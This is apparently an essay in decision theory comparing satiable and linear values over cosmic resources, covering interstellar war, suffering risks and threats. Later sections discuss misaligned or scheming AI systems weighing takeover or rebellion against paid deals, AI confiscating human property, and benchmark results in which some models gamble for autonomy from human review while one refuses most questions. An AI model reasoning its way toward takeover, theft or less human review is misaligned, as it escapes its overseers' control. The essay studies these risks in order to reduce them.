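A satiable holder with ten billion stars is barely worse off if a war burns half of them, but the war may also kill her. The dissipation rate d doesn't measure her survival, the survival of the particular people and places she loves, or whatever she may want for strangers in other galaxies. The calculations below are illustrations unless they come from a named source.

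### The risk of ruin

Let r be the probability that rivalry under divided power destroys everyone. (This r has nothing to do with Buchak's function.) If the satiable holder survives, her share gives her almost the full value, so division is worth about 1 − r to her. The gamble is worth p + (1 − p)g, as before, where g (written q earlier) is the chance that a winner leaves the losers enough. She therefore prefers division only when

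1 − r > p + (1 − p)g,

which is the same as r < (1 − p)(1 − g). The table gives the highest risk she should accept when p is 0.1.

| Chance that a winner leaves the losers enough (g) | Highest tolerable risk of ruin (r) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 |

A satiable holder should accept a terrible risk to keep her share if a winner would otherwise leave her nothing, but even a 1% risk is too much if she can almost count on a gift from the winner.

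The condition assumes that the struggle for sole control has no chance of destroying everyone. If it has a probability r_C of doing so, we multiply the right-hand side by 1 − r_C. With g at 0.8 and r_C at 0.2, the gamble's value falls from 0.82 to about 0.66, so she should accept an r of up to 0.34.

Satiable values don't protect their holder against ruin. For a linear holder, a 10% risk of ruin is as bad as wasting 10% of her resources. A satiable holder loses almost nothing from the waste, but the risk still reduces her expected value by a tenth.

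Risks also add up over time. A total risk of 0.18 allows an annual risk of about one in 5,000 if the rivalry lasts a thousand years, but only about one in 5 million if it lasts a million years. A very long rivalry is therefore acceptable only if it becomes much safer.

Spreading out can reduce the risk to humanity as a whole. Gottlieb (2023) explains in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that a catastrophe causes extinction only if it reaches every "pocket" of humanity. If ten settlements each have an independent 50% chance of destruction, the chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand. But a woman living in one of them still has a 50% chance of dying. If she mainly wants a good life for herself, r should be her own risk, which the other nine settlements don't reduce. Some dangers would also reach every settlement. Gottlieb cites Ord's example of a highly capable AI system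 whose goals conflict with ours, which would probably affect every colony if it affected Earth.

### Would settled systems fight one another?

The writer Phil Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely, and summarised the case the same year in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*. Settlers on different worlds would evolve, or redesign themselves, into different species with their own cultures and languages. Species that could not understand one another would struggle to trust one another, and each might take its neighbour's defences for preparations to attack. This spiral, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, can start even if everybody wants peace.

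On Earth, a state with a monopoly on force, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan, can stop such a spiral. Torres thinks no government could do the same across space, because a signal takes about 20 years to reach even a nearby planetary system such as Gliese 581. Deterrence would fail too, since a victim with a vast number of neighbours might not know which of them had attacked, and a strong enough first strike might prevent any retaliation. Frightened species would then have a reason to strike first.

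*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reduces Torres's argument to two premises, that peace in space requires a Leviathan and that nobody can build one there. It follows only that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, but the satiable holder needs to know how likely the war is. In the example with g at 0.8, the argument changes her decision only if it raises r above 0.18, and Torres gives no such estimate.

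The premise that nobody can build a Leviathan has some support. Gottlieb cites a study of past empires by Kohler, who suggests a government can function if messages take up to about three months each way and armies up to about six. Gottlieb therefore puts the limit of government at about six light months, but the nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, thinks delays of years or decades would matter less to people who lived much longer. Settlers might also take the law with them, if their machines could enforce it locally without waiting for orders.

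The other premise, that peace requires a Leviathan, is weaker. Hobbes thought people fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation. Ćirković argues that plunder would rarely be worthwhile, because even if settlers had claimed 99% of the stars in the Milky Way, billions would remain undefended, and taking those would be easier than fighting. As for fear, Philosophical Disquisitions asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing if they share no resources and seldom communicate.

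A satiable holder's neighbours might be able to destroy her without warning. To examine whether they could, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagined a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, each with technology at the limits of known physics. The attacker's lasers would arrive without warning, but the attacker would have to aim them using information five million years out of date, so they would miss anything that had moved unpredictably. Fast projectiles could steer towards a moving target, but a defender who saw them coming would need only to push them slightly off course. Invasion ships would have to brake, which would make them easy to see for thousands of years. Millidge, who notes that he is not a physicist, concludes that an attacker would probably spend more resources than it could gain and would almost never wipe out a prepared defender. He makes exceptions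 for attackers who hate the other side and for young civilisations that have not yet learned to protect themselves.

Torres's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the claim that attack will be easier than defence. Differences between species and the lack of a government may well create mistrust, but mistrustful neighbours have little reason to strike first if doing so can't work. Torres supports the claim by observing that defences have often lagged behind weapons, and that a short period of weakness could be fatal. Millidge's analysis is only a partial answer, because most of the neighbours who worry Torres live in the same galaxy. When a laser hits a target ten light years away, the information used to aim it is only 20 years old. Ćirković expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage at those distances too, but admits that nobody has seriously studied the strategy of interstellar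 war.

Ćirković also argues that beings who no longer evolve by natural selection would lose the aggression it produced. Losing that aggression wouldn't rule out a security dilemma, which can arise among peaceful people.

A satiable holder may still prefer divided power even if Torres is right about war. If no government can hold distant settlements together, whoever won everything would soon rule over settlements that drifted apart and mistrusted one another. In the extreme case, r_C equals r, so the risk of ruin cancels from both sides of the condition and the satiable holder prefers division at any level of danger, as long as a loser might get nothing.

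Torres instead recommends delaying the settlement of space. Someone who thinks a flourishing solar system is nearly as good as any future could accept that delay and lose little. But Ćirković objects that people will become more diverse on Earth as well, where aggressive groups can reach their opponents far more easily. If diversity leads to war, he argues, the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth, a conclusion he finds repugnant.

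### Things that no number of stars can replace

Many people want particular things to survive, such as their families, their home town or the Earth. Losing these would barely change the dissipation rate, d. The Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so destroying it would add only about 3 × 10^-26 to d if the endowment were 10^20 stars. Yet someone who gets a tenth of her value from the Earth's existence would lose that tenth however many stars she owned. Even a 1% chance of losing the Earth would reduce her expected value by 0.1%, ten million times as much as wasting half her ten billion stars would.

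The defence that Millidge describes works poorly for such things. He recommends scattering a civilisation across billions of habitats on randomly shifting orbits, and treating anything built around a star as expendable. A person's home planet is in exactly the wrong place. He estimates that the lasers of a whole galaxy could deliver 10^35 watts to one spot, and that it takes about 10^32 joules to blow the Earth apart. (He says this would take ten microseconds, but his figures imply about a millisecond.)

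Rob Wiblin, who presented this analysis for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Earth's orbit is predictable billions of years ahead. He expects that within a thousand years we could have backups of our civilisation on random orbits around the solar system. Backups would save a language if enough of its speakers lived in them, but they would not save a particular valley. Whether they could save a person depends on whether she would regard a copy as herself.

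Ćirković dismisses Torres's fear of weapons that destroy whole galaxies. He calculates that an attacker would have to convert more than 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy to pull apart the stars of the Milky Way. But destroying the Earth would take about 6 × 10^18 times less energy.

Concentrated power may not protect these things either. A winner might give each person 30 stars and dismantle the Earth for its materials. For someone attached to the Earth, g has to be the chance that the winner leaves it alone. Sparing one planet takes far fewer resources than giving everyone a star, but the winner would have to care what people are attached to.

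### What happens in other people's galaxies

Some people want nobody anywhere to be tortured or enslaved. Owning a share of resources can't satisfy that wish, because it depends on what others do with their shares. The more resources other people control, the more harm they can do. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, if the settlement of space goes even slightly wrong, it will multiply total suffering by a huge factor.

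Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* considers Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. The essay argues that anyone who thinks Omelas should not exist ought to reconsider supporting space settlement, because almost any realistic outcome would be much worse than Omelas.

Divided power makes it harder to prevent every such case. If each owner independently has a 1% chance of keeping slaves, the chance that nobody is a slave is 99% when one owner rules everything, 90% with ten owners, and about one in 23,000 with a thousand. Having many owners makes it likely that at least one will be cruel, for the same reason that it earlier made it likely that at least one would be generous.

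The comparison changes if a holder cares about how much slavery there is, not just whether there is any. On average, slaveholders control 1% of the resources whether there is one owner or a thousand, and dividing power only makes the amount more predictable. Waste could even reduce the harm, since a war that burned half of every owner's stars would leave slaveholders with half as many.

Owners could agree to ban slavery, but they would have to enforce the ban. If conquest is as difficult as Millidge thinks, a slaveholding galaxy would be as safe from its neighbours as a peaceful one. The defensive advantage that lowers r therefore makes it harder to stop abuses elsewhere. A holder who cares about such abuses would want the ban in force before settlers spread beyond reach.

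### When a small amount of harm spoils a large future

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* compares two ways that bounded moral views can combine goods, such as happy lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. A joint view subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies an upper limit to the result. A separate view applies an upper limit to the goods, values the bads on their own scale, and then subtracts the second value from the first.

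Forethought compares a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose, for illustration, that f(x) = x/(x + 1). The first future is worth f(9) = 0.90 on the joint view, and f(10) − f(1) = 0.41 on a separate view that applies the same f to goods and bads. The second is worth f(5) = 0.83 on both views. The first future is therefore better on the joint view, but worse on the separate view.

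In another of Forethought's examples, a flourishing society around one star gets at least halfway to the upper limit on value, and an equal amount of harm gets at least halfway to a matching lower limit. A civilisation then settles every reachable star, some 10^22 in all, and devotes one star's worth of resources to producing harm. Its goods are almost at the upper limit, but the harm cancels at least half of their value, so the civilisation does no better than the society around a single star.

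Forethought considers separate views more natural than joint ones, and doubts that the badness of suffering has any limit. However terrible a world is, it seems one could make it twice as bad by making it much larger or its suffering more intense. In the next table, one part in a trillion of all resources goes to harm, extinction has a value of 0, the upper limit is 1, and k is one star. In the last column, each star's worth of harm subtracts 1, however much harm there already is.

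| Stars in use | Joint view | Separate view, harm limited | Separate view, harm unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | Just under 1 | Just under 1 | Just under 1 |
| 1 trillion | Just under 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10^22 | Just under 1 | 1 part in 10^10 | About −10 billion |

On both separate views, value is highest at about a million stars and then falls. Although their goods are satiable, someone who holds either view still cares what happens to the remaining stars. She would rather leave them empty, and would be glad if competition burned them.

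If harm is limited, the separate view can favour concentrated power. Suppose each owner has an even chance of eliminating all harm from their territory. With a single ruler, the expected value of the future is then about 0.5. If a thousand owners divide 10^22 stars equally, at least one will almost certainly fail, and harm in even a trillionth of that owner's territory amounts to ten million stars' worth. The value of the future is then close to zero. If harm is unlimited, concentration has no such advantage, because the expected amount of harm is the same with one owner as with a thousand.

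The separate views also affect a disagreement between Torres and Ćirković. Torres expects that somebody somewhere would run simulations in which billions of minds suffer. Ćirković replies that Torres ignores the good in such simulations, and that this good would counterbalance the bad even on the most suffering-averse moral theories. The second claim is false on the view in the last column, where more than one star's worth of harm outweighs any amount of good.

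A joint view avoids this sensitivity, but Forethought finds another problem with it. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness, adding one flourishing solar system turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. A separate view with a lower limit could imply that, once a world is close to that limit, an enormous amount of misery is worth adding for a small good.

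### Threats

A rival can also threaten to cause the harms that others most want to prevent. If those people give in, no resources are wasted and d is zero. Forethought raises this problem in its paper on moral public goods. Coordinating to fund such goods may also make it easier to threaten people with something they all dislike.

Suppose a rival threatens to fill one star system with suffering, and ten billion people would each give up a thousandth of a star to prevent it. If they act separately, each may hope that the others will contribute, and the rival may get nothing. A government that collects from everyone can offer ten million stars, so the rival has a reason to make the threat.

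Forethought doesn't think such threats would leave the threatened people worse off overall, because those people also gain from coordination. The balance may be different for people who focus on preventing harm, since they bear the risk of threats but gain less from coordination. Suppose coordination brings 10 units of good and a 5% chance that somebody carries out a threat that does 40 units of harm. Someone who weighs goods and harms equally expects to gain 8 units, but someone who gives goods only a tenth of that weight expects to lose 1. Forethought mentions this possibility briefly and doesn't estimate how likely such threats are.

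A holder who is satiable about resources can give up most of her stars and lose little that she values. But if rivals learn that she gives in to threats, they have a reason to threaten her again, and once she has too little left to offer, one of them may carry out the threat. Under a single ruler there would be no such rivals, but a ruler who wanted to cause the same harms would not need to threaten anyone first.

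## Do satiable and linear holders compete differently, and who ends up with more?

How much rivals waste depends partly on their values. Before spending resources on a contest, a holder compares the value to it of what it could win with the value of what it would give up, and both are tiny for a holder that already has nearly everything it wants. The calculations below are illustrations unless a source is named.

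### How much is a prize worth?

The earlier model of two rivals competing for a galaxy extends to n risk-neutral rivals and a prize worth v to each. In this standard lottery contest, each rival's chance of winning equals its fraction of the total spending. A rival that spends x while the others together spend X expects a net gain of vx/(x + X) − x. One more unit of spending raises the first term by vX/(x + X)², so the rival stops when this falls to 1. If all n spend the same amount, X is (n − 1)x, and

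x = (n − 1)v/n².

Ten rivals therefore spend 9% of v each, or 90% of it between them.

To a linear holder, a prize of P stars is worth v = P. Now take a satiable holder with the curve x/(x + k) and y stars that nobody can take from her. Winning raises her value by

kP/((y + k)(y + P + k)).

To compare this with her spending, we divide it by the value of one of her own stars, which is the slope of the curve at y, or k/(y + k)². The prize, measured in her own stars, is then worth

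v = P(y + k)/(y + P + k).

This holds only while her spending is small compared with y, because each remaining star becomes more valuable as she uses up the others. With ten rivals the formula is accurate to within about 6%, but with two it can understate her spending by a third.

When P is far below y, v is almost equal to P, as it is for a linear holder. When P is far above y, v approaches y + k, so she never values a prize at much more than she already owns. The table shows the percentage of its holdings that each of ten rivals spends.

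| Prize, as a multiple of one rival's holdings | Ten linear rivals | Ten satiable rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 8% |
| 1 million | Everything | 9% |

In the top row, someone with ten billion stars and a k of one star spends about nine million stars trying to win another hundred million, even though winning them would do almost nothing for her. She does so because keeping the nine million would also do almost nothing for her. Satiable values reduce the waste in contests for huge prizes, but they do not prevent fights over small ones if a fight uses up only spare resources.

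This changes if competing has any other downside. Even if she were certain to win, doubling her ten billion stars would raise her value by only one part in 20 billion, so she would stay out if taking part carried a higher risk of death than that. A linear holder would accept a risk of up to 50%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide when a social planner decides whether to accept transformative AI that would bring rapid growth but might cause extinction. In one case, a planner with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1.5 accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.0028%. The planner accepts far more risk with a coefficient of 1 or below, where the value of consumption has no upper limit.

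### When the rivals have different values

Suppose that some of the ten rivals are linear and the rest are satiable, and that all start with equal holdings. If the others together spend X, a satiable holder's first star of spending buys her a chance of 1/X, so it is worthwhile only if v is greater than X. On their own, m linear rivals spend (m − 1)P/m between them. She therefore joins in only if

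P < (y + k)/(m − 1).

Against five linear rivals, she ignores any prize larger than a quarter of what she owns. The next table shows the ten rivals' total spending as a percentage of the prize.

| Linear rivals out of ten | Prize is 1% of one rival's holdings | Prize equals one rival's holdings | Prize is ten times one rival's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 45% | 8% |
| 1 | 89% | 47% | 9% |
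| 2 | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The mix of satiable and linear holders makes no real difference to contests for small prizes. In contests for large prizes, waste stays low when there is only one linear holder, because that holder has nobody to outbid, but it rises quickly once there are several linear holders.

The linear rivals gain little from a moderate prize. If five of them compete for P, each spends 16% of P and wins 20% of it on average. When the prize is as large as one rival's holdings, each ends up only 4% richer on average than the satiable rivals who stayed out. When it is a thousand times as large, each linear rival spends everything it has. One of them then owns a thousand times what it started with, and the other four have nothing. Unclaimed galaxies would be a prize of this kind for rivals who each start with one solar system.

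### Protecting a minimum

So far, the satiable holder's own stars have been safe. Now suppose an attacker spends a stars trying to seize all of them. If she owns y stars and spends x on defence, she keeps the remaining y − x with probability x/(x + a). When she has ten billion stars and the attacker spends a hundred million, she spends all but about a million of hers, or 99.99%, and has a 99% chance of keeping that million. A linear holder in her position would spend about 9% of his stars and have a 90% chance of keeping the rest.

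Her behaviour is reasonable, because a million stars already give her nearly everything she wants, and the other 9.999 billion are useful to her only for defence. But satiable holders who fear one another could therefore waste far more than linear ones. In this model, a guarantee that she would always keep a thousand stars would hardly reduce the resources she puts into defence, since her spare stars would still be worth almost nothing to her. It would make her less willing to risk death to keep the rest. She would lose only a thousandth of her value if defeated, so she would surrender if fighting carried more than about a one-in-a-thousand risk of death.

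### Does selection favour linear holders?

Forethought's paper on moral public goods suggests that people whose values grow more slowly than their resources may end up controlling few resources. They would be less willing to trade guaranteed resources near Earth for distant ones that somebody might already occupy, even if the distant ones were worth much more on average. Forethought therefore expects them to trade most of what they have to people with linear values.

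For example, a satiable woman might hold a claim to ten billion distant stars, with a 50% chance that another civilisation already has them all. A linear man owns a million stars near Earth. If they swap, her expected value rises from half of the maximum to within a millionth of the maximum, and his expected number of stars rises from a million to five billion. Both prefer the swap, though she now owns a tiny fraction of what he can expect to have.

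The swap makes sense for her because all of her distant stars share one risk. If each star had an independent 50% chance of being free, she would be almost certain to get about five billion and would not need to sell. Forethought's argument is therefore strongest where whole regions are either free or taken.

Willingness to gamble can have a similar effect without any trade. Suppose every holder can bet repeatedly, with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. A risk-neutral linear holder stakes everything each time. Out of a million such holders, about 37 would have anything left after 20 rounds, but each of those would be a million times richer, so the group would own 38 times what it started with. A satiable holder far above her saturation level stakes only about a tenth of her wealth each time, and would typically end up about a third richer.

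Linear values thus come to control most of the resources, although nearly every linear holder goes bankrupt. Power that began widely divided ends up with the few who survive. Whether selection favours linear values depends on whether the linear holders' bets are independent. If they all bet on the same coin, the chance that any of them survives 20 rounds is about one in 27,000, and the cautious holders would almost certainly own everything left. Hanson's selection of fast settlers doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, and could favour haste among holders of any kind.

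Vallstrom describes an evolutionary pressure that favours sharing. Two equally skilled foragers are lucky on different days. If the lucky one always shares, both survive. If she keeps everything, her neighbour starves, and she starves later when her own luck fails. Sharing barely lowers her chances of survival, because the last part of a large haul adds little to them. Vallstrom expects the same pressure to act on AI systems and old civilisations. But the mechanism works when a bad day can kill, and the owner of a billion stars doesn't need others' help to survive one. A single linear holder could also claim the galaxies that a cooperative majority left alone.

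If property is secure, a satiable holder has little reason to mind this selection. The woman who swapped ten billion uncertain stars for a million safe ones has lost nearly all of her share but hardly any value, and she spends nothing on defence. Linear holders could still acquire most of the stars by buying them or claiming unowned ones. Without secure property, however, a neighbour who may be thousands of times richer would want her million stars too. She might then refuse the swap, or keep far more stars than she needs as a reserve for her defence.

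### Should AI systems have satiable values?

Bostrom warns that an insatiable AI system would stake the whole world on an even chance of doubling it. Strictly, a risk-neutral linear system is indifferent at even odds and accepts anything better. If it took the bet ten times in a row with a 51% chance of winning each time, its expected holdings would be 1.2 worlds, but it would have only one chance in 840 of ending up with anything. When many systems each gamble with a small share, the cautious ones keep what they have, but when a single system controls everything, a lost bet takes away everyone's future.

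Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI is meant to remove the appeal of such bets. It describes a system that wants only paperclips and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the system is linear, humans would have to promise it more than half the universe to keep it from trying, even if it fully trusted them. If it thought there was only a 51% chance that they would keep the promise, it would cooperate only for 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, of the universe.

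For a system with the bounded value function given earlier, with α at 0.01 per dollar, a payment of x dollars is enough if

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

Forethought calculates that this takes about $394. The system would accept that as a wage of 10 cents a day if it discounts the future at 10% a year. With an α 10,000 times smaller, the wage would be about $1,000 a day, still less than a superintelligent system's work would be worth. Such a system would also compete mildly, because a prize of P dollars is worth (1 − e^(−αP))/α to it, by the method used above for the lottery contest. At an α of 0.01, even a galaxy is worth no more than $100 to it.

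The system's trust that it will be paid matters more than the size of the payment. If it thinks it is more likely to win a rebellion than to receive its wage, no payment will persuade it, because the value it places on money has an upper limit. Forethought accepts that this rules out deals with extremely powerful systems. It hopes that earlier and weaker systems, or the same systems at an earlier stage of training, would be less sure that a rebellion would succeed.

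Making a system too satiable creates another danger. A system with an α of 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but one with an α above about 0.07 would steal the $10.

Forethought conjectures that training would also change what the system ultimately wants, but this is unclear. A rational system that values paperclips linearly, and knows that twice the resources make twice the paperclips, must also value resources linearly. To make it risk-averse about resources, training would have to change its goals, its beliefs or its rationality. Damaging its beliefs or rationality would hurt its performance on other tasks, so Forethought expects the goals to change. This is plausible if the training covers many kinds of decisions. If it covers only small sums of money, the system could learn to be cautious about those and still value galaxies linearly.

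Competition could also undermine the proposal. Forethought notes that satiable systems would be extremely reluctant to invest in risky assets, which makes it hard for them to grow rich enough to take over gradually. If some developers built satiable systems and others built linear ones, this reluctance could leave the linear systems with most of the wealth.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that a deal can work even if the AI system doesn't have diminishing returns. It considers early misaligned systems with at most about a 1% chance of taking over. If a linear system has a 1% chance of getting everything and fully trusts the promise, offering it slightly more than 1% of everything is enough to secure its cooperation. That is an enormous share for one system, but it leaves nearly 99% for everybody else. Redwood Research considers it more important that the system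 not want anything that people find deeply abhorrent.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources. Once satisfied, a system might be able to concentrate on research that humans find hard to check. The essay treats this as a backup and says developers should first try to avoid creating unintended motives.

### Would AI systems respect other owners?

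These deals assume that humans would still have something to offer after AI systems became more powerful. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that AI systems should be able to earn wages and own property. He argues that they would then rely on the property system and be reluctant to rob humans, because the theft would make everyone else's property less secure. He compares this with Alaska, whose property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution and divide that property among themselves, but everyone would then wonder whose property would be taken next. He says that industrial output fell by 80% when the Bolsheviks confiscated most Russian land and factories after 1917.

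This threat of collapse affects satiable and linear owners differently. A satiable AI system with 1% of a vast economy already has nearly everything it wants, so even a small chance of losing it is a good reason to leave property rights alone. A linear AI system with 1% would be 20 times better off owning the whole economy, even after it had shrunk by 80%. It would therefore support the confiscation if it had more than a 5% chance of ending up as the sole owner. If many AI systems of similar strength would divide the confiscated property, its chance might be well below 5%, which would give it a reason to respect property too.

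Daniel Filan, the host of the discussion, objects that AI systems could distinguish owners who produce something from owners who do not. Robbing humans who only lived off their investments then need not frighten productive AI systems. Assadi replies that those systems would expect better ones to make them obsolete, so they would not want a rule that unproductive owners lose their property. A system has this reason to oppose the rule if it expects to be overtaken and cares what happens to its wealth afterwards. The most advanced system would not have it if progress had stopped or if it could keep upgrading itself.

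Assadi's argument does not depend on AI systems needing human workers. He contrasts it with a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in which AI systems keep hiring humans for jobs such as maintaining data centres, and both sides keep the peace to preserve that trade. Once human labour was no longer worth its cost, a linear system would have less reason to keep the peace, while a satiable one would have little to gain from ending it.

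### How do today's language models treat risk and resources?

Present AI systems may not have stable values. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers disagree about how coherent these systems' goals are. Still, several recent experiments have measured how language models choose between safe and risky options.

The broadest of these, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and varied the sure amount to find the point where each model switched. In one test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 went from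 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8%. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at all stakes.

If the gamble were everything they owned, a person with logarithmic value would give up 13% of the gamble's average payoff for certainty, and a satiable person far above their saturation level would give up 25%. At $10 million, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore choose roughly as a logarithmic person would, and Sonnet 5 chooses almost as a satiable one would. But $10 million is far below the resources at issue in a takeover, so these results have the same limitation as the studies of human incomes.

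Money may also mean little to a language model, so Mikaelson and colleagues tried other rewards. Models gambled for tokens, and in some versions they were told that their final number of tokens would determine how many extra processor cores they or another AI system received. Adding these consequences, or money for a human, usually made the models more cautious. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of the added consequences.

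In a scenario closer to the question of power, models chose between a guaranteed number of decisions they could make without human review, out of every hundred, and a gamble that gave them either 80 or 10, an average of 45. Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed 14 to the gamble, and wrote that it didn't value independence for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34, explaining that 45 was more. These two chose as a linear holder of autonomy would, though they may have treated the question as an arithmetic problem.

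Some evidence supports that explanation. Across generations of OpenAI's full-size models, the sure amount that a model treated as equal to a gamble between 20 tokens and none rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.49 in GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral because the offers came in whole tokens. Older models usually calculated the average correctly too, but they more often chose against it because of details in the story. Among GPT choices that matched the higher average, the share whose answers ignored the story altogether rose from 35% in an older model to 93% in a newer one. A model that applies the same calculation to autonomy, crops and tokens may be solving such puzzles out of habit, without particularly wanting any of the three.

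Other experiments find more caution. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in average return and risk. All twelve were risk-averse, to degrees that varied between companies. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most models chose the gamble in only 11% to 38% of trials when it had the same average payoff as the sure option. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models on three tasks and finds that they all become more cautious as they perceive more risk, but their ranking by how strongly they react changes from task to task.

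None of this shows whether a model is satiable, because Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to distinguish disliking risk from having no use for a larger sum. They also used only even odds, whereas a system considering rebellion might face a small chance of an enormous gain. Opus 5.5, a newer model than those in the main comparison, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the analysis. It refused every time when the tokens were for the model itself and had no further consequences.

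The measured attitudes are also easy to change. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another place in the list could alter the value a model attached to it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that steering models towards fear made the value they placed on extra gains diminish faster, and that with one method the effect grew steadily with the strength of the steering. Buchanan and Foster also trained an openly available model to match chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices came very close to the targets. Developers could therefore probably use the same method to give a system either a satiable or a linear attitude to ordinary investments, and a company that wanted the highest average return would have a reason to choose the linear one.
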